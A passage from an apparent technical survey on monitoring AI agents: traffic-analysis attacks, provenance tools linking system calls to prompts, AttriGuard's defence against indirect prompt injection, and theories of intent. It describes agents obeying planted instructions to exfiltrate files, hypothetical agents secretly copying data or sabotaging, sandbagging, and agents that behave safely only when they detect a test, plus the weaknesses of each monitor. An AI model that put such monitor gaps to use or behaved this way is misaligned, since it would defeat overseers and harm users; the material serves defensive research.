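McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tested whether this sequence reveals the topic (*Whisper Leak*, 2025). They sent each of 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each question 100 times, and up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the traffic and tested them on wordings held out of training. The classifiers' scores were higher when they found more of the money laundering questions and raised fewer false alarms. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The lowest score was 71%.

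Real traffic contains far fewer conversations on any one topic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation among 10,000 others. They report that, for the same 17 models, an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. The experiment is too small to establish this. A classifier that made no mistakes on 11,716 unrelated questions could plausibly still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, an observer who found 20 of the 100 target conversations in a million would also flag about 256 others, so only 7% of the alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively.

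McDonald and Bar Or also tested three defences, such as adding random padding to each message. For one model that was hard to protect, each defence lowered the classifier's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added padding, which McDonald and Bar Or believe makes the attack too weak to be a practical risk for now.

In a larger study from September 2026, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models. They identified the model from the traffic with 97.7% accuracy. They also sorted prompts not used in training into six categories, such as summarising and writing code. They were right 67% of the time using only the replies, compared with 17% for guessing. Code and mathematics were the easiest to confuse because their answers have a similar structure.

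Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, and identified the task with up to 90.7% accuracy. But accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the agents in the test were organised differently from those in training. The classifier always assigned one of the ten labels, so it would have mislabelled any other kind of task. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which deals with unapproved agents on company computers, says that traffic analysis gives only a probable answer and cannot attribute the activity to a particular program or user.

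Correctly identifying a question's topic reveals little about the person asking. A student, a bank employee checking the rules, and a launderer could all use the same words to ask whether money laundering is illegal, so even the full text of the question would not show which of them wrote it.

### Deception, sabotage and deliberate underperformance

Some of the conduct that most worries safety researchers is defined partly by its aim. A false statement is deception only if the speaker means to mislead, and damage is sabotage only if someone causes it on purpose. A low score is deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, only if the model could have done better and held back. No check in this section establishes the aim, but each kind of conduct has another part that leaves evidence.

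| Conduct | What an outsider can check | An innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Whether a statement was false, and whether the system had received the correct information | A mistake or a careless summary |
| Sabotage | What damage occurred, which action caused it, and whether the task required that action | A wrong command or a misunderstood request |
| Deliberate underperformance | Whether the same model did better on the same tasks in other conditions | Different instructions or tools, chance, or a fault in the service |

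Suppose agent B tells its user that it deleted some temporary files and changed nothing else. The record of system calls shows that B also edited the task list, so the statement is false. If the agent program's log shows that the result of the edit went back to the model, the model had the correct information when it wrote its report, but it might still have summarised a long job badly.

The same caution applies to people. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor may mean that the operator lied about the machine's work, but it doesn't prove this. Kimpson describes a case in which everyone is honest and the alarms go off because the inspectors recorded only one of the three kinds of work the operator declared.

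In a sabotage case, an investigator can often trace the damage to a single command. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, the investigator can use the record to check when it did so and whether it had listed the contents first. An owner who considers such a loss unacceptable can forbid the deletion whatever the reason, but this would also stop an agent that had a good reason.

Detecting underperformance requires a comparison, because a single low score could just reflect low ability. If a model solves 80% of a set of problems in one setting and 50% in another, output checking can show whether the provider ran the declared model with the declared settings both times. If it did, that would rule out a cheaper substitute or a bug like Anthropic's as the explanation. The investigator would still have to repeat the tests to rule out chance, and keep the instructions and tools the same.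 If the model held back in every setting, there would be no higher score to compare against.

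## Tying an agent's system activity to the request behind it

To judge whether agent B's task called for a nightly copy, an investigator needs both the record of B's edit and the request B was working on. The two are usually stored separately. The kernel's records contain the edit but not the request, and the agent program's log contains the request but may omit most of what a command did. If B handled several requests that day, the investigator must also work out which one led to the edit.

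Since 2025, several research groups have built tools that join records of an agent's system activity to records of the requests behind it. Some of these groups call the distance between the two the "semantic gap", which changes the term's meaning slightly. In virtual machine introspection, the problem was to find processes and files in raw memory. The newer tools get processes and files by name from the kernel and have to find the request behind them.

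### Matching text with system calls

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight, which runs on the agent's own machine. It collects the decrypted text of messages between the agent program and the model, as well as the system calls that start programs, open files and make connections. It collects both with eBPF, a facility for running small, restricted programs inside the Linux kernel, so nobody has to modify the agent.

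A busy computer makes a huge number of system calls. AgentSight keeps only those from the agent's process and its descendants, and then uses three clues to link a call to one of the model's replies:

- **Ancestry:** the agent started the process, directly or through other processes.
- **Time:** the call came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the call.

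Suppose the model's reply contains an instruction for agent A's program to add the backup line to the task list. A moment later, the program starts bash, which opens the task list and writes to it. If the reply named that file, the timing, the parent process and the file name are all evidence that the write came from that reply.

Any single clue can mislead. An agent doing two jobs at once may receive two replies within half a second, and a reply may mention a file that the agent was going to open anyway. Zheng and colleagues write that the clues together "definitively establish causal relationships", but they also describe their linking method as heuristic, and they did not measure how often the links are correct.

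AgentSight then passes the linked record to a second language model, which is told to act as a security analyst. This model returns a written explanation and a confidence score. Zheng and colleagues chose a model over fixed rules because they wanted to detect problems nobody had anticipated.

A coding agent did three programming tasks, each three times with AgentSight and three times without. The tasks took 0.4% to 4.9% longer with AgentSight, and 2.9% longer on average.

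In one of their three case studies, they asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's documentation led the agent to a web page containing a hidden instruction to send a system file to an outside server, and the agent obeyed. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, running from the page visit to the file transfer. The second model rated this as an attack with high confidence because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

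The other two cases involved no attack. In one, an agent repeated a web search with the same faulty arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the other, six agents worked on one software project, and 3,153 events remained after merging. The record showed the agents waiting for one another and retrying when another had locked a file.

The cases show that the method can work, but not how reliably. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the second model flags honest work.

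### When the effect comes hours later

Agent A might edit the task list in the afternoon, but cron does not start the backup until midnight. AgentSight would link the edit to the user's request but miss the backup, because cron is not a descendant of the agent and AgentSight's filter discards whatever cron does. Even without the filter, a delay of several hours is far outside the time window.

Bao and colleagues designed AgentLoupe for such cases. Instead of working out links afterwards, it gives each new prompt a numbered label and passes the label along as the agent acts:

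1. When a labelled process starts another process, the new one inherits the label.
2. When a labelled process writes to a file, the file gets the label.
3. When any process later opens or runs that file, it gets the label too.
4. When a labelled process connects to another computer or sends data, the connection gets the label.

If A's prompt had label 12, bash would inherit the label and pass it to the task list. At midnight, cron would get the label by opening the list and pass it to the backup script's process, which would pass it to the connection with the archive machine. An investigator could then look up label 12 and find both the request and the midnight connection.

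Labels can also spread too far, a problem researchers call dependency explosion. Cron starts tasks for everyone who uses the computer. If it passed A's label to every task, unrelated maintenance would look like A's work. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new label for each independent prompt and keeps only a cross-reference to the old one. It also prevents a label from replacing a newer one or one from another session. Users can set labels to expire or exclude files that cause confusion.

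Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In one, an agent set up a harmful scheduled task, and AgentLoupe traced the task's network connection back to the original request. In the other, an agent left a malicious instruction in a file that later sessions would read. A new session then received an ordinary request and followed the planted instruction instead. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the label on the file. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight's design would have kept it from making either link, but they leave a side-by-side test of the two systems on such attacks to future work.

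They did compare the two tools' speed on one machine, averaging five runs:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without passing labels | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The figures are increases in completion time. The negative figure is presumably random variation, since a monitor should not make compiling faster. Most of AgentLoupe's slowdown comes from passing the labels.

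Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe attaches a label wrongly or fails to attach one, or how accurately the language model reviews its records. A process that opens a labelled file gets the label even if nothing in the file affects what the process does next. A correct label therefore shows only a route by which the request could have influenced the process.

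### Leaving out the prompt, or leaving out the link

*Agent-Warden* describes a simpler tool that does not read prompts at all. It gives every process and file a mark, *m*, which is 1 if the process or file has a connection with the agent and 0 if not. When an event could carry influence from *u* to *v*, the tool updates the mark on *v*:

*m*(*v*) ← *m*(*v*) ∨ *m*(*u*)

Here ∨ means "or", so *v* has a mark of 1 after the update if either *u* or *v* had one before. The update applies when process *u* starts process *v*, when process *u* writes to file *v*, and when process *v* reads file *u*. It also applies when process *u* ends and *v* is its parent, even if *v* never used anything that *u* produced. The designers accepted this over-linking so that they would not lose track of short-lived helper processes.

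In their test, an agent's script wrote a file, another program renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script later read it. They ran this 30 times for each combination of two versions of the tool and two kinds of processor, and recovered the whole chain every time. The tool slowed a demanding series of file and process operations by 0.2% to 3.5%. It does not cover network connections. It also keeps the marks in memory, so a restart before midnight would erase the link between an agent and its backup. Even if the mark survived, it would show only that the backup was somehow connected to an agent, not which request led to it.

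Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, worry more about wrong links than missing ones, because a wrong link can blame one agent for what another did. Their tool keeps what an agent reported separate from what the machine observed. An agent's statement that it ran a command does not prove that the command ran. To connect the two, ExecWeave looks for processes that fit the reported command and started within a few seconds of it. If *K*(*s*) is the set of processes that fit command *s*, the rule is:

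link *s* to *r* if *K*(*s*) = {*r*}; otherwise make no link.

When only one process matches a request, ExecWeave links the two but marks the link as inferred and non-causal. If two agents start bash at almost the same moment, two processes may match, and ExecWeave doesn't choose between them.

This caution does not help if the monitor missed the right process and a similar one remains a candidate. Wong and Chen built such a case, and the rule chose the wrong process. This could happen in practice because the cross-platform version of ExecWeave checks for processes only at intervals. It detected processes lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 when it checked every 500 milliseconds.

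That version is also slow. On three test programs that created many files and processes, the median increase in running time was 62%, 85% and 409%. The 409% increase was for a very short program, which took about half a second instead of a tenth of a second.

| Tool | How it links an action to its source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Process ancestry, time and matching arguments | Misses later effects through unrelated processes |
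| AgentLoupe | Labels that pass from prompts to processes, files and connections | Unknown rate of wrong and missing labels |
| Agent-Warden | Marks that pass between processes and files | No prompts or network connections |
| ExecWeave | Matches a command with the only process that fits | Can choose wrongly if it missed the right process |

All four tools depend on the kernel for their data, so an agent that took control of the kernel would bring back the strong semantic gap. Few projects address this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of records designed to reveal tampering. It also found no benchmark that tests a complete record of provenance (which process, file or message led to which later event).

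### What the tools call intent

AgentSight collects the text of prompts and replies, which Zheng and colleagues call the "Intent Stream". Prompts and replies are statements in the sense used here. Combined with the system calls, they can show that a certain request reached the model before a certain action, and that the model's reply contained the command. A second model can then judge whether the request and the action look consistent. But an agent's stated purpose may differ from its actual one.

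Another agent, C, could get the same request for a nightly backup as A but want a copy of the data for its own purposes, which the request gives it an opportunity to make. It replies that it will set up the backup and adds the same line as A. The requests, replies and system calls are the same, so a second model has no basis for treating A and C differently. Better links between the system calls and the request would not help, because they would lead back to the same text in both cases. C's written reasoning might reveal its purpose, but only if C wrote it down honestly.

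Still, many harmful actions fit the request less well. When an agent follows instructions planted in a web page, it serves the attacker, and its actions often no longer make sense as a response to the user. For example, building a program does not require sending a system file to a stranger. A monitor can stop such an action without knowing whether the agent had any aim of its own. Comparing actions with the request would also give a reason to question agent B, which made a nightly copy when its user had asked for disk space.

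Google's *Chrome Security* describes a check of this kind for the AI agent in the Chrome browser. A separate component, the Alignment Critic, examines each proposed action and rejects it if it does not serve the user's stated goal. The critic receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot influence it directly. Google acknowledges that this gives the critic less context. The model that reviews AgentSight's records has more context, but an attacker may have written some of it.

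The check works best when the request is specific. "Build this program" rules out more activity than "sort out the server", which could justify almost anything an administrator does.

A mismatch between the request and the agent's activity does not prove bad intent, because an agent that misreads a request will also do things its user did not ask for. Wong and Chen warn that even a record of file access together with network activity does not prove malicious intent. A harmful action may also match the request. In Bao and colleagues' scheduled-task example, the attacker is the person giving the agent its instructions, so a monitor that only compared the request with the action would find nothing wrong. It would need another basis for flagging the action, such as a rule against that kind of connection.

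### Replaying a step to find its cause

A record may show that an agent read a web page and then sent an email, but not whether it would have sent the email without reading the page. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replaying the agent's decision with the influence of outside text reduced. It aims to detect indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read.

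It might seem simpler to ask the agent why it acted. He and colleagues consider this unsafe, because an agent that has already followed a planted instruction can invent a respectable reason for doing so. Their defence, AttriGuard, tests the decision from outside, before the action takes effect:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as sending an email, and AttriGuard holds it back.
2. AttriGuard copies the conversation so far. It leaves the user's request and the agent's earlier actions unchanged, but another language model rewrites the outside text to keep the facts and weaken any instructions. For example, a command to send a report becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send it.
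3. The agent's model receives this altered copy and chooses its next action again.
4. If it proposes the same call, AttriGuard lets the original call go ahead. If it uses the same tool with different details, another model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task. If it does not use that tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call.

Keeping the earlier actions fixed matters because an agent that started over might take a different but equally reasonable route. Its final action could then differ for reasons unrelated to planted instructions.

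He and colleagues define the quantity that they would ideally measure as the control effect of the outside text on a tool call *c*:

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

Here *p* is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the original text, and *p*₀ is the probability if the text still supplied facts but could not steer the agent. If the call sends an email, and *p* is 0.90 and *p*₀ is 0.85, the control effect is about 0.06 using natural logarithms, so the text made little difference. If *p*₀ were 0.009 instead, the effect would be about 4.6, and the text would be the likely cause. Companies that sell access to models often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks only whether the call reappears.

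*MELON* (2025) describes an earlier test that keeps the outside text but replaces the user's task with a neutral one that normally needs no tools. If the agent still proposes the same tool call, the outside text probably caused it.

He et al. tested AttriGuard mainly on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. They ran four standard attacks against four models from 2024 and 2025. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, the most effective attack succeeded in 33% of cases. With AttriGuard, none of the attacks succeeded on any model.

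An automated attacker then studied the defence and made up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini and 6 with Llama 3.3. Against the other defences tested this way, the attacker succeeded in 25% to 82% of cases.

The extra steps roughly tripled the average time per task, from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 with Llama. AttriGuard also blocked some legitimate actions. Llama completed about 20% fewer of the travel tasks. These can need up to 18 tool calls, and each call is another chance for the replay to differ by accident.

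All the attacks that got through were meant to make the agent visit a particular website. An agent might reasonably visit a website to gather information for its user, so a mild suggestion was enough, and the visit still seemed sensible after AttriGuard had weakened the text. The test also has little basis for a judgment when the user delegates the decision. If someone asks an agent to carry out whatever is on a to-do list, anyone who can edit the list can direct the agent. He et al. excluded such cases from their tests.

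Outside text can also legitimately change an agent's action. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English or Bob if it is not. The page determines who gets the email, as the user intended. The title of a 2026 paper on such tests, *Influence Is Not Authority*, makes the same distinction. According to the paper's subtitle, these tests can make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

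AttriGuard compares two runs, which provides evidence that no single trace contains, but it tests only the effect of outside text. Suppose agent B adds its backup line because of a tendency it acquired in training. Weakening the text that B has read would change nothing, so B would propose the same edit in the replay and AttriGuard would let it through. The edit fits neither of the two categories that He and colleagues use: actions that the user's task supports and actions that outside text drives. This is a limit on AttriGuard's scope, since they designed it to detect planted instructions.

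### Recording links without claiming causes

Agent libOS (Zhang, 2026) is a layer of software between an agent and the resources it uses, such as files, other programs and online services. It records which model call led to which tool call, which permission allowed the operation, and what result came back. Zhang contrasts these links with AttriGuard's and says they show only explicit connections between steps in the software, not whether the user's request or some other text caused the model's choice.

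Agent libOS uses "intent" in yet another sense, to mean a record it saves before carrying out an operation that affects something outside it. If the computer crashes before the result comes back, the record shows that the operation may have happened. Agent libOS then marks the outcome as unknown and does not automatically repeat the operation, since repeating a payment, for example, could charge someone twice. The record describes the planned operation and would be the same whatever the agent hoped to achieve.

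For Zhang, a complete record contains every link that the rules require, but it does not show that the action was safe, that the model reasoned correctly, or that nobody altered the database. Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced a decision from what justified it. If an agent acts on a false note in its memory, a record can correctly trace the action to the note, even though the note did not justify the action.

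Agent libOS relies on permissions, not judgments about purpose, to prevent harm. Learning new skills or writing new tools does not give an agent any more access. An optional language model can look for suspicious requests and refer them to a person, but it cannot grant a missing permission. In Zhang's tests on 33 scripted tasks, the system carried out 119 effects, none of them unauthorised. A simple wrapper around the same tools let through 20 unauthorised effects out of 29. The scripts fixed the agent's actions in advance, so these results concern the permission checks and not how a model would behave.

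Agent B's permissions for freeing up disk space might not include changing the task list. In that case, Agent libOS would refuse the edit, even if B only meant to make a backup before deleting files.

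## Intent, and why the same actions fit several

Agent B may have made the extra backup to keep a private copy of the data, or as a clumsy precaution. Both explanations fit every step B took, but they differ on its intent, meaning the aim it acted for. To choose between them, an investigator first needs to know what would make one of them true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something later, doing something intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts. The question about B is what the copy was for, which concerns the intention with which B acted.

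### Aims, side effects, motives and beliefs

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Her main example is a man pumping poisoned water into a house's supply. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" gives the intention behind the previous step, but the man makes only one set of arm movements.

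Now suppose the man knows about the poison but only wants to do his job. He moves his arm in the same way, and the water poisons the same people. Their poisoning is then a side effect that he foresees but does not aim at. (Everyday speech is less tidy. By the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, he still poisons them "intentionally", although he does not intend to.)

An effect can also be the opposite of the aim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of a doctor who intentionally removes part of a patient's lung to save the patient from cancer, but the patient dies from the operation. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish that a system was misaligned, because an aligned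 system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none.

Motive is a wider notion than intention. In Anscombe's example, a man kills someone because that person killed his brother. His aim is that person's death, and his motive is revenge for something that has already happened.

To separate intention from belief, Anscombe imagined a man with a shopping list and a detective who follows him and lists what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that the difference appears when a list does not match the basket. The detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. An intention works like the shopper's list and a belief like the detective's. The words "nightly copy to the archive machine", found by a monitor in an agent's memory, could be a plan or a description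 of something that already exists.

Standing values, such as honesty or concern for others, affect many actions. A hotel porter and a passer-by may carry a stranger's suitcase upstairs with the same intention of getting it to the right floor. The passer-by may do it out of kindness and the porter because the job requires it.

The philosopher Michael Bratman emphasised that intention also involves commitment, not just a person's strongest desire. Someone may want dessert more than anything else on the menu without having decided to order it. A person can also have an intention before acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who intends to review a book but has yet to open it. Similarly, an agent that plans to copy data next week may not have done anything yet that a monitor could record.

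### Intent as what an agent would have done otherwise

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose a test for telling an aim from a side effect. Roughly, an outcome is intended if the agent would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis wants Rufus dead for an inheritance and has nothing against Sibella. He would not have planted the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it could not affect Sibella, so by this test he intends only Rufus's death.

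The rough version fails if Louis wants both of them dead and either death would be reason enough. He would still plant the bomb if it could harm only Rufus or only Sibella, so the test would imply that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by considering outcomes together. They look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if settled regardless of what Louis did, would leave him with no reason to plant the bomb.

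Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this work. In a simplified form of their definition, an agent that does *a* intends outcome *o* if there is an alternative action *a*′ for which:

*U*(*a*′) < *U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*a*′ with *o* guaranteed)

Here *U* is the value the agent expects, given its own beliefs and preferences. The agent prefers *a* to *a*′ as things stand, but *a*′ would be at least as good if *o* were certain to happen anyway. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would rather keep the garage if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if something else were going to destroy the car anyway.

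Suppose agent B makes its copy as a precaution, and values a safe backup at 10 and the effort of editing the task list at −1. Adding the line is worth 9, and leaving the list alone is worth 0. If the user were certain to have a safe backup anyway, leaving the list alone would be worth 10, which is more than 9, so B intends the user to have a backup. The copying also makes the computer run slowly at midnight. If the computer were going to run slowly anyway, leaving the list alone would still be worth no more than 0, so B does not intend the slowness.

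The same test separates the possible aims of the two agents. The table shows whether each would still have a reason to add the line if a given outcome were certain to happen anyway:

| Certain to happen anyway | A, which wants the user to have a backup | B, if it wants a copy for itself | B, if it is taking a precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user gets a backup that the agent cannot read | No | Yes | No |
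| The agent gets a copy that the user cannot use | Yes | No | Yes |
| The computer runs slowly at midnight | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A and a cautious B have the same intent by this definition, but only A's user asked for a backup, so the same intent does not imply the same permission. Only the first two rows distinguish a self-serving B from a cautious one, and they describe situations that did not occur. The record covers only the run in which nobody guaranteed anything.

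Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent also intends the means to its end. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, and if someone might switch it off first, it intends to prevent that too. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot would not need to bring it about.

Intent also depends on what the agent believes. In another of their examples, a man on his way to kill his uncle loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to kill him that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. A record of B's actions does not show what B believed about the archive machine, such as whether B thought it belonged to the user.

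Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude what lawyers call indirect intent, which covers side effects a person was almost certain to cause. If someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it, they indirectly intend the passengers' deaths, even if they don't want the passengers to die. To apply this standard to an agent, an investigator would need to show that the agent foresaw the harm. A log may be good evidence of that, for example if it shows that the model received a tool's warning that a command would delete the only copy of a database.

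### Many aims behind one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out what an agent wants from what it does. Researchers represent the agent's aims as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and its behaviour as a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is the best possible.

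Infinitely many reward functions fit the same behavior. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to each. These changes are harmless because they keep the agent's preferences in the same order. But a reward function that gives zero for everything also fits, since it makes every policy equally good. Functions that represent quite different aims can fit too.

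Suppose one reward function gives a point if the user has a backup, and another gives a point if the agent has a copy for itself. On B's computer, adding one line to the task list achieves both, so both functions reward it. They would reward different actions if the user already had a backup elsewhere, or if the agent could not read the archive machine.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) report in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observers can resolve this kind of ambiguity, but only if they watch the agent act in a wide enough range of environments and the agent always chooses the best action. Neither condition holds for a monitor on one computer, because it records only the situations that happen to arise, and agents make mistakes.

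### When the agent may be bad at getting what it wants

Armstrong and Mindermann show that these mistakes create a harder problem. They split an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which stands for whatever turns the agent's aims into actions, including its biases and errors. Together these produce the policy *π*:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer can learn *π* but has to infer both *p* and *R*. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits any policy, because some planner will always turn one into the other. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme pairs that fit whatever an agent does. Applied to B, they would be:

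| Planner | Reward function | What B would then want |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always follows B's actual policy | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action B takes, 0 for any other | Exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action B takes, 0 for any other | To avoid everything it does |

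Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not rule these out, even though they seem absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe the planner and the reward function. Given a description of B's policy, building any of the three pairs takes only a few more instructions, so they are among the simplest explanations. A realistic account of an agent's aims and biases would take a longer program. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in that account gives an agent with opposite aims that plans as badly as possible, and this takes hardly any more code.

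Part of the argument is informal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that their conclusion holds for reasonable languages, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely. But they assume an observer who can already predict everything the agent will do, so collecting more behaviour would not remove the problem.

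They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about how the agent plans or what it wants. People routinely do this with one another, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. An investigator could assume that B is competent because the same model does well on tests of system administration. Under that assumption, B is less likely to have made the copy because it misunderstood its task. But test scores measure a model's competence only if it was trying to do well, so this reasoning already assumes something about its aims.

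### When an agent can recognise a test

Developers often rely on a model's behaviour in tests to judge how it will behave in use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines what good behaviour in tests can prove if a model may be able to tell that it is being tested. The main theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a limited set of situations.
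- The agent's behaviour can depend on signs that it is in a test.
- Two possible agents behave identically in every situation that the test covers but differently in some others.

Under these assumptions, no analysis of the test results can identify which of the two agents the evaluator has, because agents that behave identically in the test are equally likely to produce any given result. The theorem depends mainly on the third assumption, so it is only as relevant as that assumption is realistic. The ability to recognise a test is one reason to take that assumption seriously.

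Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In the tests, guardrails always mark the safe path, but in later use they appear only half the time. A robust agent avoids the lava either way. A conditional agent keeps to the safe path when it detects many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 simulated test runs each, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional agent 0.008%. In use, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional agent 48.4%.

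Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to respond differently when its instructions described a test. This shows that such models can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

Another of Santos-Grueiro's results is more encouraging for evaluators. An agent can behave differently in tests only to the extent that something gives the test away. Suppose tests and real use are equally common. Let *I* be the amount of information that the agent's surroundings carry about which of the two it is in, and let *V* be the largest difference between them in the probability of any kind of behaviour. Then:

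*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

If the surroundings contain no clues, *I* is zero and the agent must behave the same way in both. Even if the surroundings carried less than 1% of the information needed to recognise a test with certainty (*I* = 0.005 in natural units), the formula would allow a difference of 10 percentage points.

Santos-Grueiro does not claim that behavioural tests are useless or that a model passing them is probably deceptive. A monitor has an advantage over a test because it observes the agent in real use and can record a shortcut when the agent takes one, but it covers only the situations that have come up so far.

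### Intent as a pattern in behaviour

These arguments treat an agent's aim as something behind its behaviour that an observer may fail to find. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected this picture, holding that a system has beliefs and aims if others can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. On this view, intent is a pattern in everything the system does and would do, and there is no hidden fact beyond that pattern.

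This view defines B's intent by what B would do in other circumstances, such as if the user already had a backup or the archive machine were unreadable. It also rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd planners, because part of what Dennett meant by attributing aims to a system is treating it as rational. This is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must add.

Dennett's view also settles the earlier case of the two physicians who send the same X-rays for an outside test, one for the patient's sake and one for the fee. If a change in the insurers' rules would make them act differently from each other, their dispositions already differ. If no change in circumstances would, Dennett's view implies that they have the same intent.

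Many philosophers would disagree that intent is only a pattern in behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the usual approach explains intentional action by treating intention as a mental state. On that view, two agents can act alike while their mental states differ. Anscombe denies that an action is intentional because of some extra feature present at the time. The difference between these views matters less to a monitor than it may seem. Even if intent is only a pattern in behaviour, a single log contains a small part of the pattern, and several patterns may share that part. Observing the agent in more varied situations helps more than recording the same situation in greater detail.

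Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that works this way, called behavioural intention. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin right in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course. On an ordinary level, both agents would have run to the end and reached the coin.

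They also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it gave advice about the aspirin instead. By the behavioural definition, this change is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

The method can also mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and claimed to know already how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the name may have made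 it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence changed more than the outcome it was meant to guarantee. The same problem can arise when anyone replays an incident with one detail changed, as investigators did after one in July 2026.

Ward and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, their behavioural definition of intent agrees with the one based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences. The agent must choose the best action in every altered situation, and it must change its behaviour only when the change makes it better off. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

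### How much one action should change a suspicion

An observer who cannot establish an aim can still estimate how likely it is. The following figures are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose that 1% of agents have a bad aim, such as copying data for themselves, before anyone looks at what they do. Let *b* be the probability that an agent with a bad aim takes a certain action, and *g* the probability that any other agent takes it. After observing the action, the probability of a bad aim is:

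0.01*b* / (0.01*b* + 0.99*g*)

If *b* and *g* are equal, the result is still 1%, however harmful the action looks. This restates, in terms of probability, the earlier argument that a monitor must give identical traces the same verdict. If *b* is ten times *g*, the result is about 9%.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 agents have a bad aim, and that half of those 10 add an unrequested backup, as do 5% of the other 990. Then about 55 agents add a backup, and 5 of them, roughly one in eleven, have a bad aim. That might justify asking B's user about the copy, but concluding that B was stealing data would usually be wrong.

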